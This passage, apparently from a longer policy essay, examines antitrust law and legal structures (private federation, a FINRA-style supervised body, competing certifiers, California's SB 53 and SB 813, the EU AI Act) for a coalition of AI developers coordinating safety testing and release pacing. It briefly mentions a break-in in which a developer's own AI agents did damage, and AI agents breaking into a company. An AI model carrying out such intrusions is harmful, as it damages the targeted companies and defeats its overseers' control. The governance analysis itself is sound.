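The table's entries for the power to exclude are judgements made after the outcome was known. Indiana's board took four years to close the Lawrenceburgh branch. If the branch had caused the others to fail, the same board would probably appear in the table as weak.

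## Antitrust law and legal forms for an AI federation

When German auditors reported a badly run cooperative, its central institution could stop lending to it. If American AI developers jointly cut off a rival in the same way, the rival could sue them. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and businesses and consumers who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times the loss. Most of the successful federations had the power to exclude, but using it would be legally risky for an AI federation.

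### Tests, delays and boycotts

American courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they do any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then try to show that it also helps competition, for instance by improving the product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

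Shared safety tests should usually pass antitrust review, because they give developers a way to compete on safety. Without them, customers can't easily judge how safe a model is.

An agreement to delay releases is harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that nobody can defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and the case for "pacing the frontier" is close to that argument. Delay also doesn't always help the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

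The antitrust risk would depend largely on how a federation worded its rule. A rule such as "Release a model once it passes these tests" lets each developer go as fast as its own testing allows. "Nobody releases before June" limits competition directly, as does a shared cap on computing power. In the game from the opening section, a federation could probably enforce full testing within existing law, but an agreed slowdown would be much riskier.

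Punishing a violator can amount to a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with somebody. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. The guild had its own inspectors and tribunals and fined members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941, partly because it acted like a private government.

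A later case involved Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a cooperative that bought office supplies for about 100 shops and expelled one of them without a hearing. In 1985 the Court ruled that such expulsions are not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something its competitors need.

This creates a problem for an AI federation, because expulsion is legally safest when it harms the expelled member least. A federation could withdraw a safety certificate with fairly little legal risk if it followed fair procedures. But if Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to stop renting computing power to an expelled developer, they would be withholding the kind of resource the Court had in mind. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), already worries about such chokepoints. He said in August that competition among model developers looked healthy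 and that the bigger risk was monopolies in chips and energy squeezing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

### The September lawsuit and the official response

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down. Amodei's essay appeared that day, and his rivals endorsed it. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

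Anyone bringing an antitrust case must prove that there was an agreement, and praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break antitrust law. A standards body with a written rule on delays would be much easier to challenge.

If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, their total loss would be $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay all of it, so antitrust law already imposes a kind of mutual liability on rivals that cooperate unlawfully.

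*OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown might break the law. Altman nevertheless said that the companies could begin without an exemption. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem, writing that the government need not take part in safety talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them.

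Officials have been sceptical of the idea. In 2025 Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, preferred the "scalpel of antitrust" to the "sledgehammer of regulation", Dallas Express reported. Her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, said in April 2026 that he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By then the companies had begun to seek a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, which the administration called "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

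*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

None of these officials called common safety testing illegal. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Many wanted guidance from the agencies, and almost none wanted Congress to pass a special exemption. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition.

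### Where a federation could find protection

A federation could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but it would not stop the states or private plaintiffs from suing. Neither would any waiver that the antitrust agencies could issue without a new law.

Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in a 2004 law. A body that notifies the government of its work is judged under the rule of reason and pays only single damages if it loses. However, the law does not protect the companies taking part. The body must also be open and balanced and allow appeals, so one controlled by three developers might not qualify.

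The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them an antitrust defence. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes give developers more room to coordinate on safety than the talk of an antitrust waiver suggests.

In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The exemption would help developers warn one another but would not cover a joint delay or a boycott.

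Official encouragement does not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case, oil companies accused of propping up prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their conduct. The Supreme Court said that only Congress could grant immunity. On that reasoning, the White House accord would not protect its signatories if they agreed among themselves to delay a model.

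State law can protect companies that regulate one another from antitrust liability, but only if the state actively supervises them. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused the board antitrust immunity because no state official was reviewing its decisions. By the same logic, a state that required every developer to join a federation but did not supervise it would give the federation little protection.

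Federal supervision protects a self-regulator from antitrust liability only if it covers the decision in dispute. In 1963 the New York Stock Exchange lost an antitrust case after it made its members cut their private wires to an outside dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The exchange was a self-regulator under federal law, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then had no power to review that kind of decision.

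European Union law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that improve products or technology. The restriction must be indispensable to the improvement, consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, and real competition must remain. In its guidelines, the European Commission favours standards that are voluntary and open to all. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI federation would risk similar penalties if its minimum standard became a ceiling.

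### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

Thomas's proposal would put the federation under a federal agency. His model is FINRA, which writes and enforces the rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC. Brokers must belong to FINRA to trade with the public. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. Most of its directors must be independent of the industry.

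FINRA drafts a rule, the public comments, and the SEC approves or rejects it, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. They can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Thomas wants Congress to create a similar agency for AI and require every developer above set thresholds to join the Frontier Model Forum, which the agency would recognise as the self-regulatory organisation. Each member would get a board seat alongside independent directors, and developers would lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules. If a model scored above a danger threshold on a biological-weapons test, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. A developer that released the model without them could be fined or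 have to withdraw it, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing.

Compulsory membership would solve the federation's worst problem, which is that a developer can escape a penalty by resigning. Thomas also expects the statute to protect members from antitrust claims when they agree on common standards. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that METR's monitoring, unlike bank supervision, has no serious government penalties behind it. A supervised organisation would meet that objection. German associations disciplined cooperatives without a public bank supervisor, but they could withhold credit.

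Constitutional law might delay an AI federation's heaviest penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court found that a private body probably cannot make the final decision on who may stay in business. An AI federation could not reasonably wait weeks for a review while AI agents were breaking into another company. The law would need to let an official at the overseeing agency confirm an emergency pause within hours.

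FINRA's history is mixed. In 1994 two economists showed that Nasdaq dealers avoided prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, so someone who bought and later sold 1,000 shares could pay $125 more than with a gap of an eighth. FINRA's predecessor, the industry's self-regulator, had not stopped the dealers, and the SEC made it put more outsiders on its board. Bernard Madoff's fraud later went undetected for years. Thomas argues that a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, though he accepts that each would have far more political influence.

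### Competing certifiers and SB 813

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers would choose whether to take part and which body to use. Those that met its standards would get protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Ball prefers several private regulators to one, and wants them to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of inspection.

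The protection gives developers a reason to stay certified. In the earlier six-firm example, each firm expected to pay $0.4 billion a year for its own disasters. If all of those came from customers' misuse, certification would save each firm that much, and the firm would accept inspections that cost less than that. But if courts rarely held developers liable anyway, certification would be worth little. Ball's protection also covers only misuse by customers, so losing its certificate would leave a developer no worse off in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the developer's own agents did the damage.

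Competing certifiers may become lenient to attract clients. To guard against this, the proposal would let the government strike off a certifier after a serious lapse by one of its members, and all its members would then lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore avoid a certifier that admitted careless ones, and rivals would have a reason to watch each other, much as under mutual liability. Thomas objects that this pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members. He would set a minimum size, and thinks a certifier that large would be nearly a self-regulatory organisation. The government might also hesitate to strike off a body that had certified most of the largest developers.

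Ball suggests that certifiers could also pass safety research between developers. Sharing research could save developers effort, but doing so directly might break antitrust law.

California's Senate Bill 813 would create something similar. According to Thomas, a state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", which could grant liability benefits to the developers they approved. Developers would have no direct role in writing the standards and could decline to take part. The bill was still pending in April 2026, and supporters would have to reintroduce it if it did not pass before California's two-year legislative session ended that autumn.

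| | Who must join | What a rule-breaker could lose | Antitrust position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private federation | Nobody | Its certificate, membership and any deposit | Usually the rule of reason, with more risk for delays and boycotts |
| Thomas's supervised organisation | Every developer above a threshold | Money, the right to sell a model, or the right to operate | Strongest, where the agency reviews decisions |
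| Ball's competing certifiers | Nobody | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | A certifier can pass information between rivals |
| SB 813 | Nobody | Its verification and liability benefits | Better if the state commission reviews decisions |

### Laws that already bind developers

A federation could also use existing laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they use industry standards. If a developer wrote a federation's rules into its framework, breaking them could violate state law, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

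That would give a private rule some public force, but $1 million is less than 0.001% of the $131 billion Mowshowitz counted at Anthropic. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes its reasons, so without a separate contract it could remove the federation's rules as easily as Anthropic rewrote its own policy.

SB 53 helps more with observation because it requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It says New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, and that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A federation's auditors could check some of the companies'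 claims if the state trusted them.

The FTC offers a similar route, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that FTC Chair Ferguson intends to use this power against deceptive claims about AI. A developer that advertised a federation's certificate while secretly breaking the federation's rules would be an obvious target.

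The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to fine them was due to begin in August 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Developers can use an official code of practice to show that they comply, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. A federation could require its members to follow the code and audit them, and members could show the results to the Commission. But the Commission decides whether to fine anyone, and it has no duty to enforce a federation's additional rules.

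### Capture and barriers to entry

The most common objection to all of these forms is that the largest developers will write the rules to suit themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers mostly lack them.

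Companies have used safety standards to exclude competitors before. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit into its model electrical code. They won the vote, and a plastic conduit manufacturer sued. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that one of the steel companies had no immunity from the antitrust claim. But the plastic conduit stayed out of the code for a while, and a small AI company might not survive long enough to win such a case.

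Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly keep anyone out. This is convincing for frontier companies. A $50 million audit would add 1 percent to a $5 billion training budget, but 50 percent to a $100 million one. His argument therefore depends on exempting smaller developers.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would exempt models below the frontier and update the threshold regularly. Ball explains that a fixed threshold would gradually catch smaller companies, because today's frontier soon becomes ordinary. He would regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers update models too often for a model to be a stable unit of regulation.

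Open-weight developers have a harder problem because, as Ball points out, they often cannot monitor how people use their models, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A rule that required monitoring would in effect ban open weights at the frontier. Hassabis offers open-source representatives seats on the board, but they could lose every vote. If a federation thinks a particular open model is too dangerous to release, it should say so publicly and let an outsider review the decision.

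Thomas responds to the concern about capture by arguing that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. He would add independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to overrule the organisation. These precautions are sensible, but most depend on the agency, which the industry could also lobby.

### Hassabis, Altman and Amodei on government's role

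Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan in the summer of 2026. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to lead. Hassabis borrowed from FINRA, Altman from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Amodei from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

| | Hassabis | Altman | Amodei |
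|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run the system | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum | A federal agency, possibly using authorised private evaluators |
| What would make developers comply | At first nothing, later access to the US market | Access to frontier models and markets | Compulsory testing |
| Who could stop a release | The standards body, once its tests became compulsory | The forum, by refusing certification | The government, from the start |

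Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily share models with the proposed body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The plan suits a government that is not ready to legislate, but developers could ignore the body during the voluntary stage, and nothing guarantees that testing would become compulsory.

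Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for the most government power. Developers of large models would have to have them tested by outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those risks, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. Private evaluators could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. They would resemble Ball's certifiers, except that developers could not opt out.

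Altman's plan, set out in the *Financial Times*, is the only one of the three that focuses mainly on other countries. According to Axios, the forum he proposes would certify countries as well as companies. It might reach foreign developers that an American industry body can't, but governments would have to negotiate it first.

All three executives have since settled for the more limited SAFA, but Amodei has continued to press for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out both principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary measures.

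Hassabis also wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. If the body were under federal oversight, a statute could protect such a slowdown from antitrust claims. Without that protection, a slowdown agreed through SAFA would give plaintiffs a much stronger case than the one filed in September.
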